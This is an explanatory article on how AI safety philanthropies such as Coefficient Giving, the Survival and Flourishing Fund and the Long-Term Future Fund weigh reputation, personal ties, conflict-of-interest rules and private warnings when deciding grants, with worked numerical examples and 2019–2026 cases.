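# Informal reputation and whisper networks in AI safety grant decisions

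## How do AI safety funders decide, and where does reputation enter?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of the field grew out of the effective altruism and rationalist communities. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of the independent work, and their staff often know the applicants or know someone who does. Critics on the EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites used by those communities, say that grants therefore depend on acquaintance, rumor and whisper networks, which are private channels for passing on judgments about someone who usually cannot see or answer them.

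### The funders

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare.

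The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of a panel. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes a planned main round of $14–28 million, plus $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Manifund is a website where people post proposals in public and donors choose among them. It also helps run programs such as Surplus, an incubator for software startups that had raised $1.5 million by mid-2026, according to *Find funding fast*.

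The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is closing, is a donor-supported fund within EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It became known for small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. LTFF has explained its scoring in unusual detail, so outsiders can follow its procedure more closely than other funders', but that procedure covers only a small part of AI safety funding.

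Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders can also revoke their pledge, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) points out that the size of the giving depends on the share price. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year to all causes. A few percent of that would exceed everything Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety this year.

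### One application at LTFF

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) told its donors how it evaluated applications. The fund assigned each one to a principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could add their own scores. If the average was above a threshold, the fund approved the grant. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. It then rose to 2.9, at a time when applications were unusually good and donations unusually low. In the year to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, with an average size of $34,600.

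Managers scored applications carefully only near the threshold. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a prestigious university who shows some signs of ability but whose proposal the fund does not find very compelling. Signs of dedication or a better track record would improve Zhang's impression. Deceitfulness would damage it, and so would "rumors or indications of sketchiness" too mild for the community health team to investigate. That team, at the Centre for Effective Altruism, receives complaints about people and organisations. So at least one LTFF manager openly counted rumor as evidence in cases where a small change in score could decide the outcome.

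A one-point change in one manager's score can reverse a decision. In an invented example, three managers give an application 5, 3 and 1, so its average of 3.0 passes a threshold of 2.9. Then the third manager hears a private warning about the applicant and lowers the 1 to 0. The average drops to 2.67 and the application fails, although the other two managers have not changed their minds and may never have heard the warning.

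The same application would have passed at the earlier threshold of 2.5. A lower threshold does not make rumor harmless, though, because other, weaker applications would then sit just above it. When one manager takes off a point, the average falls by a third of a point if three people have scored, and by a whole point if the principal investigator scored alone. A warning can also lower a score by more than praise can raise it, since a manager who starts at 3 can go up by two points or down by eight. These calculations do not show how often a warning actually decided a case.

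This procedure is now mostly out of use. In August 2026 the managers announced, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that they were stepping back. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million among existing applicants and other projects and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Applications already queued would still go through LTFF's "normal process", though the managers did not restate the scale or the threshold. Much of the remaining money would go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses SFF's method. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected its first round to disburse $15–25 million. EA Funds promised that the Transformative AI Fund would have open applications, grants typically below $150,000 and quarterly reports, but published no scoring rule with the announcement.

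### How Coefficient and SFF differ

Coefficient's approach is more holistic. A grantmaker, someone who evaluates applications and decides or recommends which to fund, investigates a proposal and makes the case for it, usually to senior staff who must approve it. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed several Coefficient grantmakers, describes AI safety grantmaking in general as less quantitative than some other philanthropy. Grantmakers usually combine personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. There is no score for a warning to change, so it becomes part of an overall impression, and even a colleague with the whole file might have trouble working out how much it affected the decision.

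SFF uses a different kind of panel. It planned on six recommenders for the main track of its 2026 round and three more for each of two smaller tracks. Recommenders write a marginal value function for each project they evaluate, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do once the project already has a given amount. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and allocates a share of the money according to each one's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

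The panel doesn't average its scores, so one enthusiast can get a project funded that the rest of the panel thinks mediocre. In the example above, the manager who gave the application a 1 would never have funded it, so a warning could change the decision only if it reached the enthusiast.

Reputation can still matter before the panel starts work. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a Speculation Grant, an early grant that SFF's "speculators" can approve from their budgets at any time of year. Over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had one. A recommender can also add an application directly, although SFF says this is rare.

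### Where reputation enters

An open application form helps only people who know about it. Funders do advertise. In 2025, for example, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. But according to 80,000 Hours, most grantmakers spend much of their time looking for people to fund. They search at conferences, send their calls for proposals to groups they think relevant, and read new work to find people with interesting ideas, whom they then ask what they would do with a million dollars. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was well placed to run a fellowship on practical policy skills, so he suggested it and Coefficient paid for it. The institute had already considered the idea, and the offer persuaded it to go ahead, but someone whose work no grantmaker has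 come across does not get such an offer.

After receiving an application, grantmakers talk to people who have worked closely with the applicant and to neutral experts who can judge the applicant's output, since applicants have a reason to present themselves well. Often the grantmaker already knows the applicant. This was almost by design at LTFF, which relied largely on managers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it wanted to support, such as safety research or running organisations, and only a minority on grants. In a small field, such people will have met many of the applicants, so funders need conflict-of-interest rules.

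Reputation also enters through other funders. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about adverse selection, the risk that better-informed funders have already turned down a disproportionate share of the projects that reach them. Part of a grantmaker's job is to find out whether this has happened and whether the earlier funders were right. The quickest way is to call those funders, who may also give a private warning.

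### Four things that go by the name of reputation

Critics often conflate four kinds of information that deserve different amounts of trust. Track record is what the applicant has done, in a form others can inspect. A reference is the judgment of someone with direct knowledge, whom the grantmaker can question. Social closeness is the grantmaker's tie to the applicant or the applicant's friends. Rumor is a claim the grantmaker has not traced to a witness.

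In an example from 80,000 Hours that blends a few real cases, an applicant's last project failed because the applicant screamed at subordinates. Since then the applicant has been to anger management training and seems to get along with the current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to still count the past behavior as a risk.

The answer depends partly on how the grantmaker knows. The project's collapse is part of the applicant's track record. A former subordinate's account of the screaming is a reference, and the grantmaker can ask how long ago it happened and how bad it got. A grantmaker who shares an office with the applicant and has only seen good temper there is relying on social closeness, which may mean better information, misplaced leniency, or quite possibly some of each. If the grantmaker has only a remark from a friend of a friend that the applicant is "difficult", that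 is rumor. It may well be true, but without a date the grantmaker cannot tell whether the behavior came before the training, so the training cannot count in the applicant's favor. If three people repeat the remark, the grantmaker also cannot tell whether they are describing three incidents or the same one.

That last problem gets worse when managers score separately. If all three managers in the LTFF illustration hear the same story and each takes off a point, the scores become 4, 2 and 0 and the average falls to 2.0. The scores then look as if three people had independent doubts.

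### Why funders lean on personal knowledge

Part of the reason is that the grants are small. Several weeks of professional investigation would cost a good share of the average LTFF grant of $34,600. Applicants are also often unproven. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all. At that stage there is little finished work to judge, so the grantmaker ends up judging the person.

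Results do not help much either, because they come slowly and most are disappointing even when the funder has chosen well. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time, compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. EA Funds expects most of the successor fund's grants to yield modest returns or none. A grantmaker who works this way cannot learn much from a single failure and may wait years for a success that shows whose judgment was good.

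Grantmakers are also in short supply. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At LTFF's average grant size, that would be about 870 grants, which is more than three every working day and more than LTFF made in nine years. Coefficient makes much larger grants, but a single call for proposals can still bring in 500 projects. With that many to review, a sentence from a trusted colleague saves a great deal of time.

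Hiring more staff might change this less than expected. LTFF's outgoing lead doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main bottleneck, and argues in the closing announcement that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of an area without many years of prior experience in it. In the lead's view, the field has a greater need for the ability to notice important things that others underrate. If that is right, funders will still want people who work in the field to make decisions, and those people will still know the applicants.

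Each of these reasons is stronger for some grants than for others. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which was more than LTFF gave away in its lifetime. A formal evaluation would cost a small fraction of that, and outsiders can examine an established organisation's work. Relying on personal knowledge is easiest to defend for small grants to unproven people, though many of them will have nobody in the field to vouch for them.

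## Do people who know the grantmakers have an advantage?

The 2019 grant reports from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are unusually frank about why fund managers chose each recipient. *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grants worth $875,150, and *August 2019* (2019) covers 13 worth $415,697. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation, and in several cases that manager knew the recipient personally.

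### The 2019 grants

In August one manager disclosed ties to three recipients, whose grants totaled $53,000, about an eighth of the round. One recipient lived with the manager for about six weeks, including when the fund made the grant, and was helping with odd jobs at the time. Another was a company run by the manager's friend and former housemate. The third had been a friend since they were undergraduates at the same university.

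For the grant to the current housemate, the fund added a second opinion from another manager, Oliver Habryka. Habryka cited the recipient's results in mathematics olympiads, which anyone could check, and useful work on summer programs for talented students. But Habryka had also met the recipient before and formed a good impression, so the second opinion still came from an acquaintance, though a more distant one.

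In April the same manager had recommended $30,000 for someone they had once founded a software company with. The explanation mentioned the company as part of the recipient's background but did not label it a conflict. The manager gave the same two reasons for this grant and two others that month: the research directions were promising, and the manager learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the recipient. The second reason cannot apply to an applicant who has never talked to the manager, however good their research is.

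Habryka was more explicit about why it helps to be known. One April grant went to a researcher who had been in the field's network for several years. Habryka reasoned that it was easier to help such a person find the right job than to bring in an equally skilled outsider, who would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. This is a deliberate preference for people in the wider network, rather than for a manager's friends. In another case Habryka doubted the applicant's line of research and would probably not have recommended the grant without the endorsement of researchers Habryka trusted. The April grant Habryka felt least sure about went to someone Habryka did not know very well. That applicant still got the money, partly because $10,000 was the smallest sum in the round.

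Some readers on the EA Forum thought managers should withdraw from a decision when a friend applied. Another reader noticed that most of the people funded for independent AI safety research in the two rounds had little or no online presence, and would have looked first at people who wrote good posts and comments on LessWrong. Habryka was keen on such people too, but said that few of them had applied, while some of the grantees had come through one manager's networking. One of the LessWrong writers the reader had named replied that the fund had turned down their low-effort application in the previous round, when they didn't much need the money. They were about to apply seriously but still had no references, because they knew few people in the research community.

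### LTFF's rules

At the time, LTFF had only an informal procedure for conflicts of interest, which Habryka described on the forum. The managers voted in a shared spreadsheet with a row for each application. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in that row, and the others decided whether the manager should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could also veto a grant. So far, the group had always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. This may be because the managers judged their own conflicts well or because they did not like overruling each other.

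*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) put a written policy up for comment in February 2020. The draft defined ties in some detail, with close friends, for example, being people who spent roughly four hours a month together, alone or in small groups. Because the managers expected to make a significant fraction of their grants to people they already knew, the draft required few recusals and relied on publishing the ties instead. Under it, the manager could probably have voted on all four of the 2019 grants described above.

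Donors also asked about conflicts of interest in a survey that year. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), EA Funds intended to adopt stricter rules for grants to people its managers knew personally. By early 2022, EA Funds had an internal policy, still labelled a beta version, that reversed the default.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | 2020 draft | 2022 internal policy |
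|---|---|---|
| Current romantic partner | Recuse | Recuse by default |
| Housemate | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie | Recuse by default |
| Close friend | May vote, but discloses the tie | Recuse by default |
| Published disclosure | Expected for many ties | Optional |

Under the 2022 policy, a recused manager left the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. The manager could still offer an opinion, as an outside reference would. If nobody else at the fund could judge the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation. In one of its examples, a technical AI safety applicant lived with the only manager who understood the research area. EA Funds would discuss the conflict carefully and might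 still make the grant.

The change tightened the voting rules, which gave donors better protection against a biased vote. But it also loosened the publication rules, so donors could no longer see how often a conflict had come up or how often the fund had used the exception. Later in 2022, the new head of EA Funds said this was still the current policy and that a polished version would follow at some point.

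LTFF's closure makes it less clear which conflict rule applies now, because EA Funds announced the successor fund without setting out one for it. Habryka started Lightcone Commons, which will distribute most of LTFF's remaining money, and is also one of the LTFF managers who will help allocate it. Lightcone waived its 5% fees on this money, which would be at most $140,000 on $2.8 million, to avoid the perception of a conflict. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but pointed out that the more important conflicts concern who gets the grants, since many recipients will probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

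### Open Philanthropy's approach

In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", its term for giving the way a venture capital firm invests, Open Philanthropy explained why it did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. It compared grants by the good they would do on average. It would value a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, because 10% of 5,000 is 500. If a few projects do most of the good, a funder does much less good when a rule makes it miss one of them.

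Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, so some of its staff were friends with the people best suited to advise it or receive its grants. Its executive director, who wrote the essay, lived with friends who shared an interest in effective altruism and valued their opinions highly. He conceded that when the case for a grant is hard to separate from the relationships around it, there is a "greatly elevated risk" that the funder isn't being objective. To reduce the risk, staff would tell decision-makers about their ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. Even then, Open Philanthropy would sometimes back a project that many of its staff's friends supported and few other people cared about.

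This is a good argument against the rule the director was rejecting, under which friends could neither advise Open Philanthropy nor ask it for money. LTFF's critics wanted a milder rule, under which the friend can still apply and the grantmaker can still pass on information, but someone else decides. That rule has much smaller drawbacks, as long as someone else is able to decide.

The next year Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was about 23 times what LTFF gave in its two 2019 rounds combined. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as the executive director, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. It had consulted its technical advisors about the grant, along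 with other AI labs and safety organisations, but did not say whether these two had taken part.

Open Philanthropy also counted existing informal relationships between the two staffs in the grant's favor, because they would help the organisations communicate. This was reasonable, since it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. But those relationships were also a reason to distrust its judgment about the grant.

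Readers could weigh this because Open Philanthropy had published the ties. Five months later, it generally stopped publishing them. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, its thinking about what was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It also removed most past disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally.

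Larks, a forum user who commented on *Request for Feedback*, thought this was a mistake and trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less as a result. But Larks accepted that Open Philanthropy had less need to publish than LTFF, because it mainly advised a few very rich people who could presumably see the private details, while LTFF's donors had only the public reports. This distinction seems right for donors, but it doesn't address the needs of rejected applicants or of other funders, who may treat a large Open Philanthropy grant as a sign of quality without knowing how close the parties were. The privacy argument also has some force, especially for romantic relationships, but it is weaker for a former employer or a business partner.

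The current rules are more formal. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires every grant investigator to list relevant relationships, including close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team recommends what to do. It may tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or require the investigator to withdraw, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Coefficient also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as the executive director did at OpenAI. The public summary does not provide for telling outsiders about a conflict.

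### Is strict recusal workable?

Habryka made the most detailed case against recusal in the 2020 discussion. For most LTFF grants, only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the people to judge it, and these were also the managers most likely to have a conflict. The fund's managers all worked part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant. If the one knowledgeable manager withdrew, the fund would usually turn the project down. Otherwise the others would take the recused manager's word for it, and they would mainly be voting on how much they trusted that colleague. Habryka also worried that recusal would discourage projects from working closely with grantmakers, since those that did would be at a disadvantage. Habryka preferred to keep the conflicted manager's vote but look harder for outside references.

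Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still supply information and the others would have to investigate the grant more thoroughly, which Habryka wanted anyway. Another commenter argued that the policy achieves nothing if managers with large conflicts of interest effectively make the decision regardless.

SFF shows that recusal can work among people who know each other. In a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, recommenders declared their conflicts after looking through the applications, and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant, though the other recommenders could. Because an application needs only one enthusiastic recommender to be funded, losing one often made little difference.

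One recommender's withdrawal does less harm to an unusual project's chances when the panel is larger. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each recommender independently has a 20% chance of seeing the project's merit. If one of six withdraws, the chance that at least one of the other five will back it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. At a fund where only one other manager understands the field, the chance is 20%, and with no such manager it is close to zero. Habryka's objection is therefore strong for LTFF at the time, which had a few part-time managers with different specialties. It is much weaker for a funder that can pay for a second qualified opinion, as Coefficient can.

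Even under SFF's rule, the remaining recommenders often belong to the same community, so their opinions are not really independent and the 67% is too optimistic. The rule also covers only ties strong enough for the panel to call them conflicts. One recommender from the 2021 round included associating with insiders while avoiding a clear conflict of interest in a list of things that would help an organisation get money, though the recommender did not approve of everything on the list. An applicant gains more from an acquaintance who speaks well of them and may still vote than from a close friend who has to withdraw. Outsiders cannot always check for such ties, because some recommenders are anonymous. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), three of that year's twelve recommenders chose to remain so.

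### How large is the advantage?

The 2019 reports leave little doubt that knowing a fund manager helped some people get grants, though they do not show that it helped less deserving applicants. Three of the thirteen August recipients had disclosed ties to a manager, but nobody outside the fund knows how many of the managers' friends applied and were rejected.

A later forum post about Open Philanthropy has a similar problem. It noted that several well-funded technical AI safety groups were in the San Francisco Bay Area and concluded that close connections with Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for funding. One reply pointed out that people who work on AI safety tend both to meet grantmakers and to receive AI safety grants, so grantees would often know grantmakers even if friendship had no effect on funding. Another listed the large grants from 2021 and 2022, which included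 $14.4 million to professors at many universities. Those grants are evidence against the need to live in the Bay Area, though not necessarily against the need for close connections.

Another approach is to see how the grants turned out. In *2018-2019 Long Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere used public information to evaluate 23 LTFF grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere judged that six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three less well than hoped and three unsuccessfully. There was too little information to judge the other six, which accounted for 36% of the money. So 11 of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge had met or exceeded expectations, a respectable result for speculative projects. Sempere left out five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest, which suggests that independent evaluators are hard to find in this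 field.

These results count against the idea that LTFF was simply handing money to friends. But the ratings are one person's judgment, and Sempere did not compare grantees who knew a manager with those who did not. The review also did not cover the August 2019 round, which had three grants with disclosed ties. Including them would have added little evidence, because the outcome of a single grant would change the success rate of the three by 33 percentage points.

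The best evidence comes from medicine. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) studied nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score proposals. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Li measured the quality of all proposals, including rejected ones, using publications on the same research and the citations they received.

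Li found that, with quality held equal, each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 2%, for example from 20% to 20.4%. But these members were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Li estimated that the benefit of their information slightly outweighed the harm from their favoritism, and that without the information the quality of the research NIH funded would fall by 2–3%.

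Li's result supports Habryka's view that a funder loses something when it excludes the people who know a subject best. It is much weaker evidence about housemates, because NIH already bars reviewers from judging their recent collaborators and colleagues at the same institution. Li therefore measured closeness between people who work on similar questions, after NIH had removed many of the closer personal ties. An AI safety grantmaker can know a research area well without being friends with the applicant, and Li's result gives no reason to think the friendship adds useful information. NIH committees also have many members, while a single manager might decide an LTFF application.

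No AI safety funder has published a comparison of equally strong applicants with and without ties to the grantmakers, which would settle the matter. LTFF probably had some of the data, since its managers noted conflicts of interest next to their votes. A researcher could assess rejected applicants by the work they produced without the grant, as Li did, but this would underrate anyone who needed the grant to do the work. The comparison would also miss people who never applied because they knew nobody who could vouch for them.

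## When should funders share private warnings about applicants?

A grantmaker who has never met an applicant can ask a funder who has. Longtermist funders prioritize humanity's long-term future, and AI safety is a large part of what they support. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch Zhang (2023) warned new funders and wealthy donors about what they might miss if they didn't ask. If a project is fairly well known in the community and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has not funded it, there is a decent chance that other grantmakers have already rejected it, sometimes for reasons they cannot publish.

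This adverse selection can be strong. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good, and the first funder accepts 30 of the good ones and 6 of the 60 weak ones. A second funder who sees only the remaining 64 is choosing from a pool that is about 16% good (10 of 64) instead of 40%, though the applications may look just as promising. The effect depends on why the first funder said no. As one reader of Zhang's post pointed out, the next funder learns nothing from a rejection if the first one ran out of money.

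The problem has continued after LTFF's main period of activity. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) told new grantmakers that adverse selection was "extremely important" and attributed it mostly to the winner's curse, in which the funder who most overrates a project is the most likely to fund it.

When a project could do harm, this becomes the unilateralist's curse, because one overoptimistic funder is enough for the project to go ahead. This could happen with SFF's Speculation Grants. About 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). If all 40 looked at a harmful project and each independently had a 1% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A good project that most people fail to appreciate also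 benefits from needing only one approval, which is one reason Zhang still wanted more funders.

### What LTFF kept private

Zhang gave several reasons for not publishing rejections. LTFF's assessments may contain private information, and writing them up takes time. A funder that publicly criticizes a small applicant may seem to be attacking someone with less power. Other people may treat a subjective decision as fact and copy it. Promising applicants may not apply if they expect public criticism.

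The post then described some rejections, with details changed and some cases merged to protect the applicants. In one case, another LTFF manager had flagged rumors about an applicant, which led Zhang to investigate. The decision rested on that investigation, which found enough problems with the applicant's integrity or character to make Zhang uncomfortable recommending a grant. Zhang's examples of such problems were credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts or harm to people at work.

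In another case, Zhang learned that a different funder had turned the applicant down, and asked why. That funder described serious doubts about the project leader's competence, which mattered more than usual because the field was sensitive. LTFF got this information only because Zhang asked. Several donors funded projects without asking LTFF about them, and told an LTFF manager they had done so because they were confident LTFF would fund the projects too, only more slowly. LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

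In a third case, sharing a warning could have done harm. Zhang had some mild worries about an applicant's history and began to look into them, but another funder had already made a grant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If Zhang had passed them on in time, the other funder might have turned down a good project.

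These cases don't show how often reputation decides a grant. Zhang chose them partly because they involved possible harm, and said that most rejected projects did not seem worth the money. The most common reason on the list was probably that an earlier grant to the same person had produced mediocre results.

### Publish it or drop it?

The commenter Yellow thought most of this information should either be made public or not be shared at all. Yellow accepted Zhang's reasons against publication but argued that they also applied to private channels. If a judgment is too subjective to publish, other funders may also take it too seriously when they hear it privately, and applicants who fear public criticism have at least as much reason to fear criticism they can't see.

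Yellow thinks funders should expose plagiarism and faked data publicly, and should admit it when a large grant achieves nothing. They should overlook a single failure on a small grant and let the person try again elsewhere. Yellow would allow private warnings only in rare borderline cases, such as someone who has failed to deliver several times.

SFF did publish one such decision in 2026. According to Manifund, SFF announced in October that it was withdrawing a recommended grant because the recipient had made public statements that SFF found contrary to its values. The recipient knew about the decision and could respond, and other funders could read the statements and judge for themselves. But everyone also learned that SFF had rejected a named person. Publication was comparatively easy here because the evidence was already public and SFF had no witness to protect.

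Another commenter, Tiresias, suggested a short list of things that funders could properly tell each other, and Zhang replied with a longer one.

| Information about an applicant | Yellow | Tiresias | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal fell below a funder's threshold | Others should judge for themselves | Don't share | Don't share |
| Verified misconduct | Publish if serious | Share | Share the funder's judgment, and the details if the source consents |
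| Poor results from an earlier grant | Publish if the grant was large | Share if the funder evaluated the work itself | Share if the other funder cannot see the work |
| An outside expert's poor opinion | Others should judge for themselves | Don't share | Share if the other funder lacks the expertise |

Zhang would also keep back anything an applicant had said in confidence, for example that a family tragedy had stopped a project.

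The main disagreement is about whether each funder should find its own experts. Tiresias thought so, because this would keep one expert's mistake from spreading. Zhang doubted that other funders had the time or skill. In one of Zhang's invented examples, an applicant claims to have a new approach to asteroid risks, and an adviser in the field says it is standard. A funder who knows no astronomers could easily miss this. Zhang has a point, but that funder could also ask for the adviser's reasons or an introduction, which would give it something to check.

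The line between competence and character is also less clear than it appears in the lists. One of Zhang's real examples was an academic who presented a common line of research as new. Yellow considered this a scientist's subjective opinion that should not circulate, while Zhang considered it a character issue because the applicant had misdescribed the work. It might have been a problem of either competence or character, since people sometimes honestly don't know what others in their field are doing. Calling such a mistake a character problem gives a funder a much stronger reason to warn others.

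Zhang's rule for misconduct has another weakness. When a source does not consent, the funder passes on its conclusion without the details. This protects the source, but the second funder doesn't learn what happened or when, so it can't easily tell the conclusion from a rumor, even if the first funder investigated carefully.

A commenter called weeatquince proposed a simpler limit, saying they were uncomfortable with funders telling each other things the funders would not also tell the applicant. Telling applicants would let them correct mistakes and would work well for judgments of research, but it works badly when the complaint itself would reveal who made it.

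Some funders were already comparing notes. LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had done so semi-systematically for about a year, although data protection made this hard for most applications. Austin Chen of Manifund said it had checked with LTFF or another funder on only 2 of about 20 grants. Chen thought checks were worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000, but that for smaller ones the delay and interruption could outweigh the benefit.

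SFF has since tried a more formal arrangement. Manifund reports that in 2026 SFF asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. SFF has named only four of the organisations, so an applicant cannot know everyone who might have given a negative opinion.

### How much screening is worthwhile?

Whether funders should share private warnings depends on how bad the worst projects are compared with how good the best are. Chen, like the ARM Fund, compared AI safety funding to startup investing, and would accept 99 failures to avoid missing one huge success. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that a grant can do harm beyond losing the money invested, which is all an investor risks. It might fund combative and unconvincing outreach, or support someone who handles dangerous information carelessly.

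Chen answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 achieve roughly nothing, so funding everything gives +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth −1000 each, so funding everything gives −1000.

Suppose that private warnings stop three-quarters of the harmful projects but also half of the excellent ones. In the first set, the funder avoids 300 of harm but loses 500 of benefit on average, so the total falls from 600 to 400. In the second, it avoids 2,250 of harm and loses 1,000 of benefit, so the total rises from −1000 to +250. Even if warnings stopped every harmful project in the first set, they would be worthwhile only if they had less than a 40% chance of stopping the excellent one.

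Chen guessed that reality looks more like the first set, and that the best projects often don't look very good at the start. One participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* leaned the other way, thinking that false alarms were safer than risking harm and that existing funders were catching the most dangerous projects. Nobody has measured how often private warnings are false alarms, so there is little evidence for either view.

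Funders should probably treat a warning of serious harm differently from a lukewarm opinion. Stein-Perlman calculates that finding a new $1 million project ten times as good as a funder's minimum standard adds $9 million of value, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the standard adds only $500,000. Funders therefore gain little by telling others that a harmless project seems slightly below average, and the remark could lead them to reject an unusual project.

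### How one complaint becomes three

Separate funders can count the same story several times, just as managers at one fund can. Suppose a former colleague complains to Funder A about an applicant, and Funder A mentions "concerns" to Funders B and C without saying where they came from. If Funder D then calls all three, it hears three warnings that all come from one complaint.

Suppose D initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant did something seriously wrong, and a complaint is four times as likely if they did as if they didn't. One complaint raises the estimate to about 31%, and three independent complaints would raise it to about 88%. D has heard only one independent complaint, so the estimate should be about 31%, but D may well reject the applicant because of the other two.

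D can usually find this out by asking each funder whether it spoke to the person who complained or heard the complaint from another funder. Funders can often answer without naming anyone. The question matters more when funders rely heavily on each other. As the commenter Michael Dickens put it, a funder should defer more to others in a field where most people investigate for themselves, and check more for itself where most people defer.

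### The grant to a project incubated by Nonlinear

In late 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of LTFF that supports community projects, gave $73,000 to three people setting up a recruitment agency. Nonlinear, an organisation that helped start new projects, was incubating the agency. By then the community health team had heard complaints about Nonlinear from its former staff and associates. Nonlinear disputes these complaints.

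The complainants had asked the team not to do anything that might show Nonlinear they had complained. This limited the team's ability to hear Nonlinear's side and prevented it from giving the fund any details that might identify the complainants. Even an unexplained rejection might have made Nonlinear suspicious.

A member of the team who advised the fund knew about the application and the complaints. After talking to colleagues, she decided not to recommend rejection. She had no concerns about the three people running the project, and they would not be living with Nonlinear's leaders, which lowered the risk to them. She had also heard only some of the complaints that later became public. But she required the project and Nonlinear to sign an incubation contract that set out their roles, because one complaint involved a disagreement over who controlled a project and its money.

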